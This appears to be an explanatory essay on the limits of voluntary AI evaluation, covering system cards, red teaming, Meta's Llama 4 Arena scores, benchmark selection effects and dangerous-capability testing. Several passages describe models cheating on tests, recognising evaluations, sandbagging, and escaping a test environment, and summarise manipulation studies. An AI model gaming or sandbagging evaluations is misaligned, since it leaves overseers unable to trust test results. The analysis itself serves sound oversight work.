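# The limits of voluntary AI model evaluation

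## What companies test before release and what the results are meant to show

AI model evaluation means testing what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Companies do much of this testing before they release a model. Testing at this stage is usually called *pre-deployment evaluation*, and it includes both the company's own tests and tests by outside groups that it allows to examine the model. The public learns the results mostly from *system cards*, the reports that companies publish with their models to describe tests and safeguards.

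Governments now rely on these results. By mid-2024 the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had all made model evaluation part of their AI safety plans, through a mix of law and company promises. Much of the testing is still voluntary, although the EU, California and New York now attach some legal duties to it.

People usually consult a system card to find out whether a product is safe to use. The card lists a model's scores under particular test conditions, and judging the product's safety from those scores takes a good deal of reasoning.

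### How an underlying model becomes an application

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across billions or trillions of words of text. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The result is an *underlying model*, a general-purpose model on which people build applications. Policy writers often call this a "foundation model." The model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each saved state of the weights is a *version*, or checkpoint. A company can change the weights and keep the product name, so one name may cover many versions.

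The term "base model" causes some confusion. Machine-learning researchers often use it to mean a model after the first stage of training, before it is trained to refuse any requests. Other people use it loosely for whatever model an application runs on, even one that has had safety training. The difference matters a lot for test results, because a model without safety training will often comply with harmful requests, and its failures are weak evidence of how the version customers get will behave.

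People use a model as part of an *application*, which also includes instructions, documents, tools, filters, an interface and users. *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of model evaluation by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, describes how an application might process a message. A filter screens the message and may block it or add to it. Another component chooses the model or tool that will handle it. The model may use a calculator, a search engine or a news service. A final filter checks the answer and can withhold it.

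The company that builds the application also writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. It may *fine-tune* the model too, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a bank's past conversations with customers.

Before training, testers can examine the data for bias or harmful content. During training, they can test successive checkpoints. Before release, they can test the finished model, with or without its filters. After release, they can test the application in use, and repeat the tests whenever someone fine-tunes the model or adds a feature. Most of the test results developers publish are for the model on its own.

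### The main kinds of test

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The Bias Benchmark for QA, for example, includes a story in which a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting, followed by a question about which of them was the secretary. The story contains no information about this, so if the model gives "man" or "woman" a much higher probability than the other, that suggests a stereotype. A model that gives them similar probabilities may still be biased elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that benchmarks are popular more because a program can score them quickly than because people agree that they measure risk well.

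*Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make a model behave badly. At a Royal Society event, 40 postgraduate students of health and climate science attacked a model while playing types of people who spread disinformation, such as a profiteer or an "attention hacker". Their assignments included getting the model to generate fear or to promote unproven products. Red teaming suits chatbots better than a fixed list of questions does, because an attacker can follow up on an answer. But the results depend on who attacks and for how long, so a red team may find nothing because the model is robust or because the team didn't think of the right attack.

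For the most serious risks, companies run *dangerous-capability tests*, which measure whether a model could help with tasks such as building a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Some of these tests are benchmarks, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Its designers treat a high score as a sign of hazardous knowledge, but the score is only a proxy, because answering questions about a pathogen is very different from growing one.

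Other tests in this group give the model a job to do. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, published a set of 159 tasks for measuring what a model can do by itself, from writing simple programs in obscure languages to building an expert AI for an unfamiliar board game. Such tests need a *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. They also need *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for instance by improving the instructions or adding tools. A weak harness or too little elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and therefore safer than it is if the capability is dangerous.

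Capability also differs from inclination. A model may be able to write discriminatory text but almost always decline to. In a framework the Ada Lovelace Institute adopted, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the evaluation company Apollo Research distinguish what a system could do given any tools, what it can do with the tools it has now, and what it tends to do. A refusal rate measures the last of these and provides little evidence about the other two.

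*Studies with users* have people interact with the model. In one called Hidden Agenda, participants chat with a bot that supposedly helps them learn about interesting topics. They do not know that the researchers have instructed it to get them to click a suspicious link, give it someone's email address, or run suspicious code in their browser. The result is the fraction of participants who do so. Multiple-choice questions can't measure this, because it depends on how people respond as much as on the model. These studies are slow, and rare compared with tests of the model alone.

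Testers often grade free-form text with an *automated judge*, a model that scores another model's answers. Automated judges are cheap but introduce their own errors; researchers have found that language models favour their own outputs. Safety tests commonly report the *harmful-response rate*, the share of unsafe requests to which a model gives an answer judged harmful or compliant. Some studies count any answer that complies, while others count only those with usable harmful content, so rates from different studies may not be comparable.

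### Who runs the tests, and on what terms

Developers do most testing in-house. A buyer may commission its own tests, and typically has some interest in finding faults. Outside evaluators include consultancies hired by the developer, government bodies that choose their own tests, and academics or journalists who may work without the developer's cooperation. When the developer hires the evaluator, the rigour of the testing depends heavily on what the developer wants. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that some developers want a hard stress test, while others may simply want results that look like compliance.

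The present system grew out of voluntary commitments that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023. They promised "internal and external security testing" before release, carried out partly by independent experts (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, archived by AGORA). CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that, according to an accompanying document, commitments mentioning particular systems applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which excluded models already on sale.

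At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's new AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In May 2024, 16 firms signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks and to have their models red-teamed internally and externally.

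The institutes that governments set up to test AI systems have always claimed less for their work than the politics around them might suggest. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, wrote in February 2024 that its tests were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". The director of its American counterpart resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). An Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The centre had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the reporter that its staff had recently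 been asked to report informally to a White House office.

US policy has kept AI model testing voluntary in 2026. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and the White House finished it by August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that companies may decline to take part. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

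Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its main demand as "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. The accord set no deadlines, but in December each company pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

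In 2026, outside evaluators were short of both time and access. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July, that their time with a model before release had shrunk, in some cases from weeks to days. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers. The company caps how much anyone can send through it, so they reach the limit before they can run a large test.

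Money is another obstacle. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from undisclosed software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws on a market where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and where hostile governments also bid.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed most of these troubles to companies giving access to their private models as a favour, which means "you have to stay on their good side". These accounts come from people with an interest in better terms, and Axios did not say how many evaluations had suffered. But evaluators gave similar accounts to the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024, saying that access often depended on their relationship with the company. One thought this could compromise independence. A company may also have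 the right to approve an outside report before publication. By contrast, British public companies must have their accounts audited every year by a registered firm, and a regulator oversees the auditors.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, also objects to the timing of the tests. He thinks outside testers should examine a model while it is still in training, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm inside the company before it is released. That same July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Pre-deployment evaluation is based on the assumption that danger begins at release, which now looks doubtful for the strongest models.

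### An early statement of the problem

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its study in July 2024, when most of the doubts about evaluation were being raised separately. Between January and April of that year, its researchers interviewed 16 experts from model developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed the research literature. The British culture ministry's research programme supported the project, but the project page, *Evaluation of foundation models*, states that the findings do not represent the ministry's views.

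They concluded that evaluations alone cannot determine whether a model, or anything built from it, is safe for people in real conditions. Three of their reasons affect how anyone should treat a published score. Developers can game the tests. Small changes to a model, including fine-tuning, can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. Testing a model in isolation also leaves out the users, interface and tools on which much of the risk depends.

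The study drew on only sixteen interviews and measured none of these effects itself. According to its notes, thirteen interviewees supported the view that evaluations can indicate that a model is unsafe but cannot prove it safe. Eight supported the view that test results neither guarantee the same behaviour in the real world nor predict what happens after a modification, and five that evaluations are easy to manipulate. The study is therefore good evidence of what informed people believed in early 2024, and some published research supports those beliefs, but experiments are needed to determine how large the effects are.

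The researchers nevertheless wrote that "sufficient effort and rigour" could overcome many of the problems with testing. They recommended public money for the science of evaluation, confidential test sets that developers cannot train on, and certification of outside assessors. They ranked exploring risks as the most viable use of evaluation at the time, followed by investigating a particular model or company, with mandatory testing before release last. Andrew Strait, an associate director of the institute, said in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that evaluations "are worth investing in", provided that legislation and enforcement back them.

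The interviewees disagreed about whether anyone would ever define meaningful evaluations and safety thresholds. Six doubted it, at least outside a very specific use, and three thought it achievable with enough research. One person is counted in both groups.

### Three inferences

Suppose a company sends its new model 1,000 unsafe requests, gets harmful answers to 10 of them, and reports a harmful-response rate of 1% in the system card. A hospital then fine-tunes the model on its letters to patients, connects it to hospital records, and offers it to patients as an assistant. Anyone who takes the 1% rate as reassurance about the assistant is making three inferences.

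The 1% score has to reflect how the tested version behaves when it receives requests of this kind. A company can publish a misleading score without lying. It may have trained the model on the test questions, which the Ada Lovelace Institute compared to seeing the exam paper before the exam, or it may have run several tests and published only the most flattering result. Even honest scores can be hard to check. Outside researchers sometimes get lower results than a model's creators, and many papers on new models omit the exact prompts needed to repeat the tests.

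A model's own behaviour can also make test results misleading. *Cheating* is raising its score by breaking a task's rules or exploiting the test software. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which is a problem if the model then behaves better than it otherwise would. *Sandbagging* is performing below its ability so that a dangerous skill goes undetected. In 2024 the interviewees worried mainly about developers. By July 2026 Chan was telling Axios that models were cheating more and learning to recognise tests, which left evaluators to guess how a model that detects a test would behave outside it.

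A test result for one version of a model may not hold for a changed version. The hospital's fine-tuned model has different weights from the model the company tested, and so does the next update the company ships under the same name. Nobody has a theory that predicts whether the 1% figure still holds, so only testing can settle it. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasted this with aerospace and medicine, where engineers and doctors can use well-developed theory to judge how far a test result applies. Without such a theory, the cautious course is to test again after each change. That is expensive, and the company that ran the original tests may be unable to do it for thousands of customers.

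**From the model to the application.** A model's test results may not hold for an application built on it, even if the weights are identical. How far a result holds outside the test is called *external validity*. Patients using a medical assistant word their questions differently from benchmark questions and leave out things that a doctor would ask about. The records may contain errors that the assistant repeats. An application may also be safer than the model inside it if it has a good filter. Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that most people meet AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy it without building it, so the inference from model to application is the one that matters to most people.

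One person interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed assessing AI safety as aviation and nuclear energy do, by starting from a specific use and covering the hazards that can arise in it. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot easily do this because it does not know all the uses, whereas a deployer knows its own. Another interviewee, an academic who develops evaluations, thought that deployers in high-stakes settings should run their own tests unless an earlier test was "sufficiently predictive or relevant for their use case", and added that often no such test exists.

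## Llama 4 and the choice of which version to test

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download on 5 April 2025 and advertised it with a score earned by a different version. The score came from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta gave the score as 1417 and attributed it to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick in an announcement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

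Arena then added the downloadable version and let visitors vote on it. By 11 April it ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that it trailed several rivals, most of them no longer new, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. This suggests that Meta had tuned it to please the voters.

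It isn't clear that Meta broke a rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta had not mentioned that the result did not apply to the downloadable version. When The Verge asked about this, Meta said that it experiments with all sorts of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Arena said, in a statement Willison also reproduced, that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

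At the same time, an anonymous post on a Chinese website, supposedly by someone who had just resigned from Meta, made the more serious accusation that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the last stage of training to make the results look acceptable (Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* printed a translation). Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI division, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reported that he attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to implementations that still needed stabilising.

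In a Financial Times interview in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks" to improve the scores, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This is an admission about choosing versions, and it doesn't support the claim that Meta trained on test questions. LeCun may not have seen it happen, because he had recently said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. But Fortune (2026) reported that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores on particular benchmarks.

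If a company takes its coding score from one version of a model and its conversation score from another, the table of results doesn't describe any single model, even if every score is accurate.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena calls each contest a battle. By May 2025, it had collected over 3 million votes.

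Ranking models by the share of battles they win would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard method for estimating skill from paired contests. It gives each model a single number for its strength and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers. On Arena's scale, if model A is D points ahead of model B, then

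P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A program finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of battles, a lead of 100 means winning 64%, and a lead of 17 means winning 52%. The method can compare two models that have never faced each other by using opponents they have in common.

Neighbouring models are often so close that the order at the top depends on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the battles can change which model comes first. Such narrow margins can't explain a fall from 2nd to 32nd, but they do mean a developer can gain places from a small advantage.

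### Twenty-seven private versions

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. The developer learns the score privately and can then decide which version to release. Only publicly available models appear on the leaderboard.

The main study of this practice is *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who assembled records of 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they explain that the study grew out of their dissatisfaction with how Arena had treated one of those models.

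The public records leave out private models, so the researchers wrote a script that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked each model to identify itself. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the rankings. Models with names like "kronus" and "deep-inertia" answered that Meta had trained them. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

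Models sometimes give wrong answers about who made them, so the counts are approximate. The three months also included the run-up to Llama 4's launch, and another company might have looked just as active before its own.

Singh and colleagues submitted some Cohere models themselves to see what a developer could gain from private testing. They entered two copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal benchmarks. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

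Arena objected in its reply that the study had left out the confidence intervals for the identical copies. The margins were 18 to 27 points on either side, so the intervals overlap, and Arena concluded that the difference was statistical noise. Arena is right, because two identical models will typically differ by about 17 points when the margins are that wide.

But Singh and colleagues' argument holds even if the copies are equally good, because a developer who can see both scores and publish either one will publish the higher, 1069. The 38-point gap between the larger variants is harder to attribute to chance, if their margins of error were similar, but it comes from a single pair.

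### Choosing the best of several scores

Suppose a developer submits N equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the true value plus a random error, so the highest score will usually belong to a version whose error raised its score. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error s, the best score will on average exceed the true value by c(N) × s, where c(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This multiplier grows slowly, from about 0.56 for two versions to 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty.

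For battles between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That comes to 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, the number at which Arena normally lists a model. The best of ten identical versions should therefore score about 10 points too high.

The versions' true scores usually differ too, because developers train them on different data or with different settings. If the true scores have a standard deviation of t, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the expected gain from picking the best version grows accordingly. The last column of the table assumes t is 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration.

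| Versions tested | c(N) | Expected gain if all are equally good | Expected gain if true scores vary (t = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 32 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 47 points |

Luck accounts for about 9% of the gain in the last column, a share equal to s²/(s² + t²). With 27 versions, that is roughly 4 of the 42 points. The other 38 are real in the sense that new visitors to Arena would also prefer the chosen version to the average one.

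Much of the public argument was about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. Arena replied that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution centred on 1200 with an arbitrarily chosen variance, and that this variance determined the result. The formula supports Arena's objection. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires true scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the researchers had no measurements to justify that spread.

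Arena ran its own simulation of identical versions, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

The revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives the 100-point figure in its main text, but its appendix on the simulation gives a gain of 50 points from 20 versions. The larger number appears to be left over from an earlier draft, and Singh and colleagues dropped it from their NeurIPS 2025 slides. The 50-point figure is the one to use, but it also assumes a spread of about 27 points in the versions' scores, and nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 versions differed.

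Arena's technical note on the simulation, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between versions. A lucky advantage shrinks as new votes come in. If a model has a lucky 14-point advantage after 3,000 votes, another 2,000 votes should reduce it to about 9 points, and another 27,000 to less than 2. Where the differences are real, Arena argues that helping a developer find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

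That's a good defence if voters prefer the chosen version because it reasons better, since its users then benefit from the selection. But if they prefer it because it writes longer answers with more emoticons, the developer has found the version that best fits the test, and new votes won't correct the score because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observed that bulleted lists and answers of a very specific length tend to do well in the Arena.

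The Decoder reported that Arena first responded to the study by saying it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This is reasonable as long as those people can use the model they voted for. They couldn't download the version of Llama 4 they had voted for, so the usual defence of private testing doesn't cover that case.

### Training on the test

A developer can also raise a score by training the model on the test. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorized answer without being able to solve a similar problem, so its score overstates its ability.

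The anonymous post about Llama 4 alleged that Meta's managers wanted to train the model on benchmark questions deliberately, but this can easily happen by accident. Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions, many of which are on the internet, and developers train their models on much of the internet. A careful developer can search the training data for exact copies of the questions and delete them, but reworded copies and discussions of the answers are harder to find.

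Arena presents its stream of new prompts as a remedy for contamination, but some of those prompts are repeats. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January.

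A developer that has seen many of last month's prompts can therefore partly predict next month's, and some developers see far more prompts than others. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends the model, while a company whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Developers also receive more prompts when they test more private versions.

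To measure how much this data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a small Cohere model three times, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training examples (0%, 30% or 70%). They tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions that Arena had selected from its visitors' prompts. GPT-4o, the automated judge, compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model.

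The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of these comparisons, the one trained with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one trained with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, the same three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. So training on Arena conversations more than doubled the win rate on Arena-like questions without improving MMLU scores.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a different test from Arena. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an automated judge, with no human votes, so the headline 112% improvement on it does not show that a developer could gain as much on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had already addressed this objection by noting that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. The correlation only partly answers it, because two tests can rank ordinary models in the same order and still give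 different results for a model trained to do well on one of them.

Even with only one training run for each mixture, the experiment supports the more modest conclusion that a model can improve a lot on a test by training on the same kind of material, without seeing the test questions or getting better at other things. Searching the training data for copies of the questions would not catch this. A developer doesn't have to train on the prompts, since it can use them to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in its other training data.

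### Who could test, and what Arena changed

Singh and colleagues also accused Arena of having an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena denied this. It pointed out that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, subject to capacity. Arena said large companies submitted more because they built more models. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as companies like OpenAI or xAI had tested.

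An earlier version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, describes anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in the same reply Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old wording was unclear on this point. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers had known about the option. Both accounts could be true, since the option may have been open to everyone but known only to some.

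They also disagreed about how often Arena shows each model to visitors. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Arena also complained that the study credited open models with only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when Arena put the figure at 40.9%. The two seem to have defined "open" differently. The revised paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

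Arena changed several of its rules after the affair. The policy that LMArena (2025) issued on 27 May explicitly allows all developers to test multiple versions. If a developer tests more than ten in parallel, Arena marks the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. Arena also promised to publish a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retirements named only 47. Starting in July 2025, it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, as it had promised, so that outsiders could reproduce it.

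The rule most relevant to Llama 4 is in the policy Arena (2026) updated on 30 April 2026. A developer may now get a preliminary score before its model's full public release, but must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

The May 2025 policy did not adopt the two recommendations that would have done most to limit selection. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, even for versions a developer later abandons, and to cap the number of private versions, for instance at three at a time. Arena kept private results private and set no fixed limit. The provisional mark addresses luck, which was the smaller part of the problem if the versions really differ. A developer can still test many versions and pick the one Arena's voters like best, as long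 as it then releases that version.

### From popularity to safety scores

Arena measures what visitors like, so its ranking is not a safety result. But picking a version by its score skews safety results in the same way, whether the company wants a high score or, as may be the case for dangerous capabilities, a low one.

Suppose the company that reported a harmful-response rate of 1% on 1,000 unsafe requests had actually trained 50 versions of its model, each with a long-run rate of 2%, and had tested each version on its own random set of 1,000 requests. The standard error of each measured rate would be about 0.44 percentage points. The company could expect the lowest of the 50 rates to be close to 1%, and could truthfully publish a figure about half the long-run rate.

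A real company would more likely give every version the same 1,000 requests. Luck would matter less, because no version would get easier questions than another, but the company would then tend to pick the version that best suited those particular questions.

Arena keeps collecting new votes after a model's release, which automatically and gradually removes the luck from the model's score. Most safety tests lack this correction, because a safety benchmark is usually a fixed list of requests and the score in the system card doesn't change. To get the same correction, the company would have to choose its version first, then test it on requests it hadn't used to make the choice, and publish that second result.

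Even this would not help if the model had learned to refuse requests in the benchmark's style. New requests in that style would give the same flattering result, so someone would need to write a different kind of test.

Outsiders could also catch Meta unusually easily because the company had published Maverick's weights. Anyone could run the released version, and Arena could put it through the same voting as the experimental one. Outsiders established the difference in less than a week. They cannot make that comparison when a company privately tests the safety of a model that customers can only reach through its servers.

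Some of the remedies proposed for Arena would be easy to copy. A system card could include a signed statement that the tested and released versions are identical, like the one Arena now requires. Willison wanted a footnote on each top Arena score giving the number of versions the developer had tried and the scores of the others. A company could publish the same information next to its harmful-response rate.

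## What company reports on dangerous capabilities leave out

A developer would rather get a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because after a high score it may have to add safeguards or delay the release. It can get a low score by not trying very hard to find out what the model can do. A developer that wants to top a leaderboard does the opposite and looks for the highest-scoring version of its model, as Meta did with Llama 4.

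### From a threat to a release decision

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist release a virus, so companies assess the risk indirectly, in four steps. They start with a threat, such as an untrained person using the model to make a known pathogen. They choose a proxy task they can test, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. They set a threshold, a score above which they will treat the model as dangerous. Then they run the test and decide which safeguards the model needs.

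Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Reaching either level brings extra safeguards but doesn't necessarily stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it had rated the model Critical in cybersecurity.

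The argument can fail at any step. If novices mostly get stuck on obtaining materials, a model's high score on correcting laboratory procedures overstates the danger. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model passes. Outsiders can check for such errors only if the company publishes the whole argument along with the scores.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or it may have lacked a tool, given up too early or put its answer in the wrong format. A determined user could fix those last three problems, so the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Testing that falls well short of a model's full ability is called *under-elicitation*. OpenAI warned in its *o3 and o4 mini system card*, published in April 2025, that more prompting, fine-tuning or a different harness could bring out behaviour that its tests had missed.

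A company's score for a model can fall well short of an outside tester's. In early 2025 Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The new model scored 0.24 and the old one 0.21, but the old one had already scored 0.51 in METR's own tests on the same tasks. At face value, the gap between the two testers' scores for the old model was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable.

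A company in a hurry has a reason to stop searching for dangerous capabilities early, because better elicitation takes staff time and computing power and may reveal capabilities that require more work before release. For instance, because OpenAI decided that o3 was below High, it did not have to produce the Safeguards Report that its framework would otherwise have required.

That incentive doesn't prove that any company has deliberately tested badly. OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version of o3, trained to answer even unsafe requests, so that refusals would not hide the model's knowledge and lower its scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic had done the same, but that neither company reported fine-tuning a model for a test's subject, which would have been a more thorough search for dangerous capabilities.

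### One attempt or ten

Even with the same model and the same tasks, a company can move the result by choosing how to count attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). A company could truthfully report either 20%, which evaluators call *pass@1*, or 89%, which they call *pass@10*.

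The two figures differ this much only if the model has some chance at every task. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others scores 20% on both. Someone who sees only a pass@1 of 20% can't tell which kind of model it is, although a model with some chance at every task is much more useful to an attacker who has time to try repeatedly.

Another method, *consensus* scoring, grades only the model's most common answer over many attempts. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The most common of 32 answers will then be wrong more than 90% of the time, so the model will appear almost unable to answer the question.

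The right way to score repeated attempts depends on the threat. A hacker can run an attack, see whether it worked and try again, so allowing several attempts is realistic. A novice in a laboratory may not be able to easily tell which of ten different answers is right. The Future of Life Institute's comparison shows that OpenAI used pass@12 for hacking challenges, consensus over 32 answers for multiple-choice biology, and often pass@1 for AI self-improvement.

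Allowing only one attempt is hard to defend, because an AI researcher can often run a model several times and keep the best result. Google DeepMind at first also allowed only one attempt on its AI research test and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

Scoring a model on one attempt per task can be reasonable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this measure, called pass@1, for a test of attacks on web applications, and OpenAI explains that an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect. Because OpenAI published its reason, readers can judge whether the scoring fits the threat.

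### OpenAI's o3 biology tests

Critics complained in 2025 that the leading companies published scores and conclusions without the reasoning that connected them. OpenAI's biology tests of o3, a model it released that April, are a good example. There were four:

- **Long questions about biological threats.** These covered five stages, from the first idea to release. The helpful-only version of o3 scored above 20% at every stage, and OpenAI noted that the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that it was becoming too easy to distinguish between strong models.
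- **Virology troubleshooting.** On 350 multiple-choice questions about failed experiments, o3 beat the average human expert's 40%. So did GPT-4o, a much older model.
- **ProtocolQA.** This has 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. All the versions of o3 scored below OpenAI's "consensus" baseline of 54%, from 19 scientists with PhDs. Only the helpful-only version with web access beat the median scientist's 42%.
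- **Tacit knowledge.** These questions are about things people usually learn only by doing the work. o3 scored below the experts' consensus of 80% but above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

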